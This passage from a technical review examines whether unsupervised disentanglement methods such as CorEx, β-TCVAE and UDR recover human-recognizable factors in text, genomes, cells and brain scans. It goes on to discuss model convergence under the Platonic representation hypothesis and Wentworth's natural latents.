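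*Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi, 2021) reports this collapse in a controlled setting. The researchers tested β-VAE and other related models, but not β-TCVAE or FactorVAE. One of their data sets had 720,000 sentences, each giving a person's name and occupation, a city and a year. An ordinary VAE with four dimensions used an average of 0.4 dimensions. To keep more dimensions in use, the researchers set β below 1, the opposite of the usual choice for images. Even then, β-VAE used only about one dimension for the four factors, so it could not give each factor its own.

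Disentanglement scores varied so much between random starts that no model was clearly best, as Locatello and colleagues had found with images. In the second text data set, some sentences lacked some of the factors. A sentence may have no adjective, for instance, whereas every object in a picture has a size and a position. A model that did well on the first data set did worse than a plain autoencoder on the second.

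Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models with good disentanglement scores gave control over the generated text. They trained models on sequences of four symbols, each with twenty possible values, and moved gradually from one code to another. With an ideal code, all four symbols changed in turn. The model with the best score on one measure changed only the first symbol, and the model with the best score on another changed only the first two.

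## Do the factors match known categories in surveys, genomes, cells and brain scans?

Psychologists, geneticists and anatomists already have categories for what they measure, such as personality traits, ancestral populations, cell types and brain regions. If a method finds these categories without being given them, that is evidence that the categories reflect structure in the data. The evidence is strongest when researchers fix the category before looking at the factors, because people who look at a factor first can often find a name that fits it. Much biological research falls in between, because researchers compare each factor with thousands of existing categories and report the best matches.

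### The Big Five

Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on a personality survey in which about ten thousand people rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with fifty statements such as "I am the life of the party". The survey's designers meant each statement to measure one of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. CorEx received the answers but no information about the traits, and it sorted the statements into five groups that matched the designers' groups exactly.

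None of the other clustering methods reproduced the five groups, even though the researchers specified how many groups to find. CorEx determined the number itself. ICA came closest, although it assumes independent signals and some of these traits are correlated. The methods Ver Steeg and Galstyan describe don't include factor analysis with rotation, a standard tool for personality surveys, so the result doesn't show that CorEx improves on what psychologists normally do.

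The survey's designers had fixed the categories beforehand, so nobody had to interpret the groups CorEx found. But the survey suits CorEx unusually well, because it has an average of ten statements per trait and each statement is meant to measure only one trait. And psychologists arrived at the Big Five largely through factor analysis, which also groups ratings that vary together, so the match partly shows that two correlation-based methods agree. A harder test would use questions written without the five traits in mind.

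The match also applies to the statements, not to the people who answered them. Each factor had only two values, so it could divide people into high and low groups on a trait, but psychologists treat these traits as matters of degree.

### Ancestry and sex in DNA

Ver Steeg and Galstyan used DNA samples from 952 people of varied geographic and ethnic backgrounds in the Human Genome Diversity Project. The observed variables were 4,170 single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people differ by a single letter. Each factor divided the people into groups, which the researchers compared with demographic records from outside the SNP data.

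They scored the comparison with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on pairs of people. Two groupings agree about a pair if both put the two people together or both keep them apart. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree. Since any two groupings agree on some pairs by luck, the adjusted version corrects for chance:

adjusted Rand index = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index).

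Suppose two of ten people come from Oceania, and a factor picks out those two and one other person. The factor's grouping matches the recorded regions for 36 of the 45 pairs of people, so the Rand index is 0.80. Random groups of the same sizes would average 0.51, so the adjusted index is (0.80 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.59.

One factor in CorEx's first layer matched Oceania perfectly, and others matched the Americas, sub-Saharan Africa and sex almost perfectly. Three factors in the second layer closely matched broader regions: sub-Saharan Africa, "EurAsia", and an "East" that included China, Japan, Oceania and the Americas.

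These are among the best results for CorEx. The demographic categories did not depend on the analysis, and luck can't plausibly explain near-perfect agreement across 952 people. But the matches may not be typical, because Ver Steeg and Galstyan labelled only the factors that substantially matched a category.

The matches make sense because CorEx favors factors that explain information shared by many variables. People whose ancestors lived in the same region share many variants, so many SNPs can carry the same information about ancestry. Sex could work similarly if the data include SNPs on the X chromosome, because someone with only one copy of that chromosome cannot have two different letters at any of those SNPs.

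### Gene groups in ovarian tumors

Gene expression, the activity of each gene, is a harder test because biologists have no complete list of the processes behind it. *Comprehensive discovery of subsample gene expression components by information explanation* (Pepke and Ver Steeg, 2017) applied CorEx to 5,371 genes in 420 ovarian tumors. They chose genes whose activity varied widely or that were mutated in more than one tumor. They set the number of factors to 200, each with three values that could represent low, neutral and high activity. A gene could belong to several factors.

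They then checked each factor's genes against Gene Ontology, which classifies genes by function; KEGG, which lists the genes in known biological pathways; and a database of protein interactions. A group of genes is enriched for a category if it contains more of that category's genes than a random group of the same size would. If a category includes 54 of the 5,371 genes, a random group of 50 would contain about 0.5 of them on average. A group of 50 that contained ten would be strongly enriched, even though its other 40 genes would lie outside the category. Enrichment is therefore a much looser standard than the near-perfect agreement in the DNA study.

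The vast majority of the 200 groups were enriched, typically by all three measures. Hierarchical clustering, k-means and PCA, also set to produce 200 groups each, did much worse. Ver Steeg later described CorEx's enrichment as four times that of standard approaches. Pepke and Ver Steeg do not say exactly how many factors had no known meaning.

Pepke and Ver Steeg chose which existing categories to attach to a factor after seeing its genes. With so many categories, some groups of genes will appear enriched by chance. They estimated how often this would happen by drawing random groups of the same sizes. The estimated share of false matches was 1% for Gene Ontology, 5% for KEGG and 10% for protein interactions. However, they estimated these rates after setting the thresholds by looking for coherent biology.

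The second layer also matched known biology in places. CorEx joined two first-layer groups under a single factor related to the immune system, even though the groups had no genes in common. One group contained genes for activating and moving immune cells, and the other contained genes for inflammation and cell death.

CorEx had no information about how long patients lived, so survival provided a separate test. Pepke and Ver Steeg tested 66 factors on the 376 patients with recorded survival times. Each factor had fewer than 100 genes and was enriched for a Gene Ontology category, so the 66 do not include every factor with a known meaning. The best single factor, related to immune signaling, had a false discovery rate of about 0.3, so roughly three in ten findings at that level would be expected to be false. Pairs of factors did somewhat better, with 16 of 21 below about 0.35.

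PCA produced a similar number of factors that could separate patients by survival, although its factors matched known biology less well. The more recognizable factors were therefore not clearly better at predicting survival.

*Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology* uses CorEx groups to summarize the activity of more than 5,000 genes in breast tumors as a small number of binary labels.

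### β-TCVAE on single cells

Researchers can also measure gene expression in one cell at a time. People can't judge such data by eye as they would a generated face, so *MichiGAN* (Yu and Welch, 2021) began with simulated cells whose generating factors were known. The 10,000 cells came from two batches and followed two paths of development, each with 20 steps. They also varied in library size, the total number of messenger RNA molecules in a cell. The table gives average scores over five runs with ten-dimensional codes, for a simulation in which development affected the genes nonlinearly.

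| Method | Mutual information gap | FactorVAE score | Rank correlation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

β-TCVAE came closest to giving each generating factor its own dimension, and only β-TCVAE had a separate dimension for the step of development. The last column is calculated like the mutual information gap but uses rank correlation, which is high only when a dimension consistently rises or falls with a factor. β-TCVAE's low score suggests that its dimensions often contained the right information without following the factor's order, so a person might find them hard to read. The results also depended on the size of the code. With four dimensions, β-TCVAE's mutual information gap rose to 0.73, but its FactorVAE score fell to 0.34, the lowest of the three.

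Yu and Welch trained β-TCVAE on 41,965 real mouse cells of 64 types and interpreted its ten dimensions after training. Starting from a connective-tissue cell in the heart, they changed one dimension at a time and looked at which real cells the generated ones resembled. Seven dimensions behaved like noise. One of the other three ran from connective-tissue and stem cells to epithelial cells, which line organs. Another ran from connective-tissue and blood-vessel cells to mammary and heart-muscle cells, and the third was related to immune cells.

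Yu and Welch connect the first of these dimensions with the mesenchymal–epithelial transition, in which mesenchymal cells become epithelial. The dimension places the two cell types at opposite ends, but this alone doesn't show that any cell changes from one to the other.

On 3,696 real cells from a developing pancreas, β-TCVAE separated developmental time and cell-cycle phase much better than the alternatives. Both quantities were fixed beforehand, but another program had estimated them from gene activity, so the test partly compared two analyses of the same kind of data.

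Even when the categories are fixed, researchers may need the labels to find the right dimensions. *Out-of-distribution prediction with disentangled representations for scRNA-seq data* (2020) compares a β-VAE with a VAE that penalizes a different measure of dependence. It illustrates both models with the dimensions that best separate cell type from experimental condition, and choosing those dimensions requires the labels.

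### CorEx topics in cells

More recent work applies the text version of CorEx to cells, treating each cell as a document and each gene as a word. *STED* (Liao and Zhao, 2026) learns topics from cells of known types and uses them to estimate the mixture of cell types in a tissue sample. Liao and Zhao tested this on artificial mixtures of known composition. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true proportions. In one version of CorEx, the anchors were genes that a published database lists as markers of particular cell types.

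| Cells | CorEx | CorEx with marker genes | LDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human blood, main types | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| Human blood, subtypes | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Human small intestine | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.781 | 0.923 |
| Mouse brain | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.900 | – |

The marker genes made little difference, so CorEx had evidently captured most of the relevant information about cell type without them. But the test is indirect, because the program uses the known cell types to work out which types go with each topic, and a topic shared by several types can still help it estimate the proportions. Liao and Zhao also chose the number of topics that gave the best correlation, which requires knowing the true proportions. The cell types were fixed beforehand, but the biological processes behind individual topics were named afterwards, from the known functions of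 the topics' genes.

### Brain scans

Anatomists have well-established names for parts of the brain, but the brain-scan studies make less exact comparisons than the DNA study. In *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation*, Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2022) ran CorEx on scans of people at rest, using the signals from 116 regions in a standard atlas. The scans were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

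In data from healthy participants in the Human Connectome Project, one factor grouped regions of the cerebellum, and another grouped frontal regions and linked them with the temporal lobe. The researchers colored each region in a diagram by its part of the brain and inspected the diagram. The anatomical categories were fixed beforehand, but the researchers did not score how well the factors matched them.

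The factors are also hard to interpret because the researchers averaged the signals of all participants before running CorEx. Spontaneous activity at rest is not synchronized between people, so averaging should cancel much of it.

Li and colleagues also compared 62 cannabis users with 64 controls, all adults who had been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as children. They measured how well the users' groups of brain regions matched the controls' using purity, the share of items that belong to the most common category in their group. Purity was 0.85 ± 0.23, which they interpret as a sign of altered connectivity. But two random halves of the control group might differ just as much. They acknowledge that they had one small data set and didn't account for variation within individuals.

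Linear CorEx can handle much more detailed scans. Ver Steeg and colleagues applied it to fMRI data with more than 100,000 voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) and reported "meaningful patterns". That is a weaker claim than a scored match with categories chosen in advance.

### Batch effects

CorEx favors any information shared by many variables, including information about how a laboratory handled the samples. Differences caused by processing samples at different times or on different machines, called batch effects, can be small for each gene but affect thousands of genes.

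Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of cells from two batches, and a gene is active in 60% of cells in one batch and 40% in the other. The gene provides only 0.029 bits of information about the batch. But if 1,000 genes follow this pattern and are otherwise independent, a factor for the batch explains about 1,000 × 0.029 − 1 = 28 bits of total correlation. Suppose also that one cell type makes up half the cells and 20 genes indicate it perfectly. A factor for that cell type explains only 20 − 1 = 19 bits. CorEx would rank the batch above the cell type, even though no single gene reliably identifies the batch.

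Whether such a factor is an error depends on the purpose. In Yu and Welch's simulation, batch and library size were two of the four generating factors, so a code scored better if it gave each a separate dimension. This can be useful, because a researcher who knows which dimension contains the batch can ignore it. But if a laboratory processes most samples from sick patients in one batch, a total-correlation penalty encourages a code that mixes batch and disease, as it does with other correlated factors.

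Pepke and Ver Steeg's comparison of tumors with normal ovarian tissue is an extreme case. All the tumors came from one research project and all 39 normal samples from another. The researchers replaced each gene's activity with its percentile within the sample to reduce differences between the projects. Several factors then clearly separated tumors from normal tissue, but we can't tell from this design how much of that separation is due to cancer rather than to the projects.

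Liao and Zhao report that CorEx was more stable than LDA when the reference cells and the tissue data came from different sequencing platforms. They conclude that its objective is more resilient to batch effects. But if all the reference cells come from one platform, they contain no platform differences for CorEx to find, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle data that combine several batches.

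Total correlation alone can't distinguish wanted from unwanted information. Yeo and Gifford, in *Disentangling unwanted sources of variation in single-cell RNA-sequencing data under weak supervision*, note that removing unwanted variation typically requires experts to identify its sources and list the associated genes. They instead use a control population of cells to help a model learn which variation is unwanted. This requires less expert work, but people still have to supply the controls.

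Some redundant signals are biological but not what researchers are looking for. Before the survival analysis, Pepke and Ver Steeg removed 14 groups of genes that they presumed reflected the genes' location on chromosomes. Tumors often gain or lose whole stretches of a chromosome, which can change the activity of neighboring genes together. Such a factor has a real cause, but it isn't evidence that the genes work together. Similarly, a factor in the newsgroup posts accurately captured an author's signature, which isn't a topic.

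### Could an unnamed factor be a discovery?

A factor without a name may correspond to something people haven't recognized yet. Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications*, suggest that disentangled codes could reveal new relationships with genetic traits or patients' outcomes. Ver Steeg reports that early brain-imaging studies with CorEx found known relationships along with "novel, biologically plausible candidate effects". A method that found only known categories would be of limited use in such research.

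Pepke and Ver Steeg present one of their ovarian cancer factors, G159, as a discovery. Several of its genes are involved in stem-cell development and in how cells package DNA. G159 alone was not significantly associated with survival, although survival seemed to differ at longer times. Combined with a factor for immune signaling, it separated patients by survival better than any other pair of factors in that run.

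The researchers then calculated the same factor for breast tumors without retraining CorEx, and it again separated patients by survival. They learned only afterwards that other scientists had already linked some of its genes to the spread of breast cancer. Nobody had connected this network of genes with ovarian cancer before.

The ovarian result is exploratory, because the researchers singled out G159 after seeing the survival curves. The breast cancer result is better evidence, because they fixed the factor before looking at those patients. But they fitted a new survival model to the breast cancer data, so they tested whether the factor was relevant, not whether the original prediction held.

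A factor may also lack a name because the list of categories is incomplete. When Liao and Zhao ran BERTopic on blood cells, one topic matched no cell-type label. Many of its genes regulate cell division, and the researchers concluded that it represented dividing myeloid cells, a kind of immune cell. BERTopic is a different method from CorEx, but a CorEx factor could lack a label for the same reason.

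The new relationships reported from brain scans have less support. In one person's scan, Li and colleagues found that CorEx grouped the left and right caudate nuclei, deep in the brain, with the frontal poles at the front. They describe this relationship as previously unknown. In the cannabis study, they suggest that an unexpected lack of connections between visual and other regions might mean altered visual perception. They didn't test either idea on other people or compare the second with any measurement of vision, so noise or a technical signal could account for both.

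If every named factor counts as a match and every unnamed one as a possible discovery, no result can count against the claim that these methods find real structure. A proposed discovery therefore needs a test it could fail, such as whether the factor appears in samples from another laboratory or predicts an outcome not used in training. G159 has passed a limited test of this kind. But even a confirmed discovery would not show that the method recovers human-recognizable concepts, because people didn't have the concept when the program found the factor.

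## Do separate training runs and different models find the same factors?

If a factor reflects real structure in the data, it should reappear when researchers retrain the same method from a different random start. This test needs no labels, so they can use it when they don't know the generating factors. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) uses this test to choose between models. It assumes that disentangled codes are all alike, while entangled codes differ from one another.

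### Scoring a model by its agreement with other runs

Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), has four steps:

1. Train many models, with several settings and several random starts for each setting.
2. For each model, choose others with the same setting but different random starts.
3. Compare the model's code with each of the others, dimension by dimension, and score each pair.
4. Take the median of the model's pair scores.

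To score a pair, the program encodes the same images with both models. A regression then predicts each dimension of one code from all the dimensions of the other, and the absolute values of the weights show which dimensions correspond. The order and direction of the dimensions don't matter, because one run may store size in its first dimension, from small to large, and another in its fourth, from large to small. The program ignores dimensions that carry almost no information, meaning those with a KL penalty below 0.01. Each remaining dimension in either model scores

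(its largest weight)² / (the sum of its weights),

and the pair's score is the average of these values.

If two runs both give size and brightness their own dimensions, each dimension has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0, so the pair scores 1. If one run instead learns 45-degree mixtures of size and brightness, each dimension has two weights of 0.71, and the score falls to 0.71² / 1.41, or about 0.35. If one run learns horizontal and vertical position and the other learns those two and size, four of the five dimensions match a dimension in the other run exactly, and the score is 0.8.

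Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models from Locatello and colleagues' benchmark, including β-TCVAEs and FactorVAEs. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, they compared its ranking of the models with those of four disentanglement scores that use labels. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR did almost as well as could be expected. Among the β-TCVAEs, UDR's correlation with the mutual information gap ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the data set and the version of UDR.

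Five comparisons per model were enough for a usable ranking. In a test with β-VAE on dSprites, UDR's correlation with one labelled score was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45. UDR also correlated with how fairly a classifier built on the codes treated different groups. The rank correlation was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.72 for the labelled scores in earlier work.

When UDR and a labelled score disagreed, the researchers inspected generated images and usually agreed with UDR. In one case, the FactorVAE score rated a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE about equally (0.77 and 0.75), but UDR scored the β-VAE higher (0.61 to 0.44), and the researchers also thought it looked more disentangled. These judgments are less convincing than the correlations because the researchers were evaluating their own method.

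UDR cannot identify a single good model among poor ones, because none of the others resemble it. It also doesn't penalize missing factors, so a group of models that all learn the same two factors can score higher than a group that learns five factors less cleanly.

### When runs agree for the wrong reason

If separate runs find the same factor, their random initialization doesn't explain it, but a bias shared by the runs still might. Duan and colleagues compared models with the same network design. They expect disentangled runs to agree because VAEs have a known bias toward principal directions, which steers every run toward the same axes.

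Those axes might not be the ones people would choose. In the earlier example, if every run learned the sum and difference of height and foot length, the runs would agree perfectly and UDR would be 1, even though neither dimension would match height or foot length.

Real factors can also fail the test. If size and brightness are normally distributed and affect the image equally, different runs may learn different mixtures of them, and UDR will be low even though both are real properties. Agreement between runs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a match with human concepts. It is more informative when the runs use methods with different biases.

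One advantage of UDR is that it doesn't require choosing a particular set of factors in advance. People can describe color by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A score based on labels treats only one of these descriptions as correct, while UDR can give a high score to whichever one the runs consistently learn.

### Learning a few stable factors at a time

Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, used UDR to guide training. They trained a population of 56 candidates, each made up of five β-TCVAEs with the same settings but different random starts. At intervals, they replaced the networks of the candidates with the lowest UDR with copies of those with the highest, and varied the settings of the replaced candidates.

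The selected models agreed strongly but learned only the factors that changed the images most. In one example, UDR was 0.90 while the mutual information gap was only 0.20. Further training did not add the missing factors.

Estermann and colleagues learned the factors in stages. After each stage, they kept only images for which the dimensions already learned were nearly constant, then trained new models on this smaller set. On dSprites, the first stage found horizontal and vertical position, the second found size, and the third found rotation and shape. They recorded the values of these dimensions and used them as labels to train a final model.

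The final models had higher average disentanglement scores than earlier unsupervised methods on both dSprites and 3D Shapes, and their scores varied much less between runs. However, the final dSprites model represented only size and position. It had lost rotation and shape, as had a comparison model trained with the true labels. On 3D Shapes, the example model used two dimensions each for floor color, wall color and object color. The researchers consider this a valid way to represent color, although the mutual information gap penalizes it.

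The stages followed much the same order as in Burgess and colleagues' test on dSprites, which suggests that VAEs are more likely to agree on factors that have a large effect on the pixels. Other properties may appear only after these factors are removed.

### Matching dimensions across runs

To combine the results of several runs, researchers first have to work out which dimensions correspond. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, do this for bfVAE, which adds a total-correlation penalty to a β-VAE with a target for how much information the code should carry. The method works on tables of data as well as images:

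1. In each run, vary one dimension at a time and measure how much each feature of the decoded output changes. This gives each dimension a profile.
2. Separate the informative dimensions from those that have stayed close to the prior.
3. Use the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference.
4. Match the two dimensions, one from the reference and one from another run, whose profiles have the highest correlation. Set them aside and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold.
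5. Average the profiles of matching dimensions.

Lang and colleagues applied this to ten runs on 3,918 white wines. One averaged dimension involved fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and is easy to recognize as acidity. Another combined density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulfur dioxide, which the researchers connect with flavor. However, they chose both descriptions after seeing the profiles.

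Alignment can also match two dimensions that mean different things, because a profile records how much each feature changes but not in which direction. For example, in a table that includes height and foot length, a dimension for their sum and a dimension for their difference could have identical profiles, because both change the two measurements by equal amounts. An average also doesn't show how many runs found a factor, so researchers need to report that separately.

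### CorEx from different starts

The studies already described provide only indirect evidence about CorEx's stability. Gallagher and colleagues suggest keeping the run that explains the most total correlation, which requires no labels, but runs with equally high values may have different factors. In the XOR example, four runs could find four different factors that explain the same amount.

For text, Gallagher and colleagues report averages over 30 runs, which show how good the topics typically were but not whether the same topics recurred across runs. For the 2014 version, the adjusted Rand index between two runs' groups would directly measure how well they agree.

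### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Repeated runs of one method differ in little besides their random start, so comparing models with different designs, goals and training data is a stronger test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that models trained on images or text recover the same underlying structure. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as the shadows that real objects cast.

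Huh and colleagues compare two models using a mutual nearest-neighbor score. For each item in a collection, they find the k items whose codes are closest to it in each model. The score is the share of neighbors that appear in both lists, averaged over all items. If k is 10 and the lists share three items on average, the score is 0.3. The models can have codes of different lengths, and one model can process photographs and the other captions, as long as each photograph has its own caption.

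Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as close together. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer codes work well for many tasks than work well for only a few, larger models are more likely to find the best code, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

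One of their examples is color, a familiar human concept. They derived distances between colors from how often the colors occur together in images, and compared these with distances that language models had learned from text. Both sets of distances roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive color differences.

Overall agreement was modest, however. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, so fewer than two of ten neighbors matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for a collection of this size. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

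### How much of the agreement survives?

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can appear more similar for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity measures rise with code length even when the codes are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

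To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeded. This correction had the largest effect on measures that compare all the distances or similarities in a collection at once. With one such measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while with the mutual nearest-neighbor score it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

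*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The nearest-neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest network of links that connects every item, and counts the links that two models' trees share. Agreement on this measure also survived the correction and generally grew with model size, but it weakened when the lengths of the shared links had to match too. Models thus seem to share more than local neighborhoods, but their distances still differ.

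*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the original comparison between vision and language for using only 1,024 images with captions. In such a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbor for a car because there are few other cars to choose from. In a larger collection, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose, while the language model might choose a caption about the same make of car.

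When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the size of the collection cannot explain the whole drop. The vision-language score stayed stable only when they set the number of neighbors to 1% of the collection. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found may be equally coarse.

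Huh and colleagues found that longer captions brought language models closer to vision models, but Koepke and colleagues found that the gains leveled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke's team also compared how the two kinds of model ranked the similarities between images in ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into categories. The correlation between the rankings was 0.75 using only the three strongest directions in each code and 0.55 using the full codes. They conclude that vision and language models organize broad categories similarly but details differently.

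Recent language models have also made the trend with ability less clear. They did not follow it on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, and they only partly followed it on tests closer to predicting text.

### The same geometry with different factors

Even perfect agreement on these measures would not show that two models had the same factors. Suppose one model has separate dimensions for size and brightness, and another has those dimensions rotated by 45 degrees, so that each one mixes size and brightness. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so every item has the same neighbors in both models. The mutual nearest-neighbor score and CKA are both 1, and the spanning trees are identical. UDR, which compares individual dimensions, gives only 0.35. Duan and colleagues rejected several measures of overall geometry because rotation does not change them.

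The mathematical argument for the Platonic hypothesis has the same limit. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealized world, certain learners learn codes in which the inner product of two items reflects how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. Rotation also leaves inner products unchanged, so the argument cannot show which properties get their own dimensions.

Two models can still share some human concepts when their representations differ by a rotation. If both place pictures of cars close together, they share something like the category "car", whatever their axes. To share a concept such as size, they need a corresponding direction or feature as well as similar distances, because people can think about changing an object's size while everything else stays the same.

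Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. This finding shows that some features recur across models, but not that most do.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into individual features, provide a more systematic test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They found similar inconsistency in three language models and with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. A widely used version that keeps only the strongest features was less consistent than an older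 one. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a complete list of the features it uses.

The unstable features still reflect some structure that runs share. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Together, however, they often covered the same few-dimensional region across runs, though each run divided that region into different features. In artificial data with known features, a run could recover the right region without recovering the individual features within it, which is another instance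 of the rotation problem.

A sparse autoencoder can therefore work well even if its features are not reproducible, a distinction that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also draws. The features that recur across runs are better evidence of shared concepts than the full list. But a feature may recur because all the runs use the same language model, so it may reflect that model's peculiarities instead of the world's structure.

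### Is the agreement due to shared human data?

Different models often learn from overlapping text and photographs, and people chose what to write about and photograph. Those choices could explain any agreement among models, or between models and people. Huh and colleagues add a related concern that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human thinking and may favor designs that do.

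Experiments show that sharing training data makes models more similar. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied how much training data two models had in common while keeping the amount of data, the task and the network design fixed. The models' CKA similarity rose steadily with the overlap, for several types of model. Giving the models more tasks in common also raised it, and increasing both together produced the strongest trend. These results don't show that shared data is the only cause of agreement.

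Architecture may also account for much of the agreement between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights had higher CKA similarity than trained ones. Among trained models, similarity was much higher before they reached a decision (0.875) than afterward (0.274), so models that encode a question similarly can still process it differently.

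*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) offers three replies to the shared-data objection. Vision and language models agree even though one learns from pixels and the other from words, so few training examples can be identical. There is also some agreement between models trained on substantially different data. Untrained models had almost no similarity on this study's measure, so architecture alone cannot explain the result. The contrast with the CKA finding suggests that the apparent role of architecture depends heavily on the measure.

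The first two replies show that models can agree without training on identical examples, but they don't rule out human influence. A photograph of a birthday party and a written description of one are different data, yet both exist because people consider birthdays worth recording. Koepke and colleagues found broad categories in both kinds of model, which they think is to be expected from overlapping internet data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that separating the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world remains an open problem.

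Data that people did not compose would provide a cleaner test. CorEx's factors for ancestry and sex are less open to this objection, because people did not compose DNA to fit their own categories, but these factors come from only one method. To test convergence, researchers would need to train several different kinds of learner on such data and check whether the same individual factors appeared in each.

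## Does the theory say that different learners must share these factors?

Experiments can measure how much models agree, but not whether they must. A theory developed mainly by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, gives two conditions under which one learner's hidden variable must also be present in another's. CorEx aims for only one of them, and penalizing a code's total correlation enforces neither, so the theory does not guarantee that other learners will share the factors these methods find.

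### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away from it. For example, a rotating gear contains a huge number of atoms, but a few properties, such as its speed and temperature, are enough to predict most of its effects. The second claim is that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts, and the third is that a wide variety of other learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

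*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) separates two claims that people often treat as one. The universality hypothesis is that many learners form similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information repeated across many parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a rotating gear is enough to estimate the gear's rotation speed, but a distant patch is not enough to work out the velocity of a single atom.

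Learners might share abstractions only because they have similar designs or training data, and some learners might ignore redundant information even if the world contains plenty of it. The measured agreement between models is evidence about whether learners share abstractions, but it doesn't show that redundancy is the reason.

An abstraction can also be useful without being unique. One learner might describe the gear by its speed and temperature, and another by two different mixtures of them. Both descriptions contain the same information, so they support the same predictions. Jenner and colleagues therefore include a further claim in universality, that learners choose from a roughly discrete set of abstractions, which includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of the two.

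### Two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, but the two hidden variables may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. She can be certain exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

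- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If there are more than two observed variables, they must all be independent given the natural latent, and each one alone must determine it.

If three records of a coin flip are all correct, the result of the flip is a natural latent, because it accounts for all the dependence among the records and can be read from any one of them. If each record is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the result is still a mediator, meaning that it still accounts for all the dependence, but reading one record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

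*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives an example with two kinds of flower. A red flower must be a tulip, and one over 1.5 meters tall must be a sunflower, so either color or height is enough to identify the species. If color and height vary independently within each species, the species is a natural latent.

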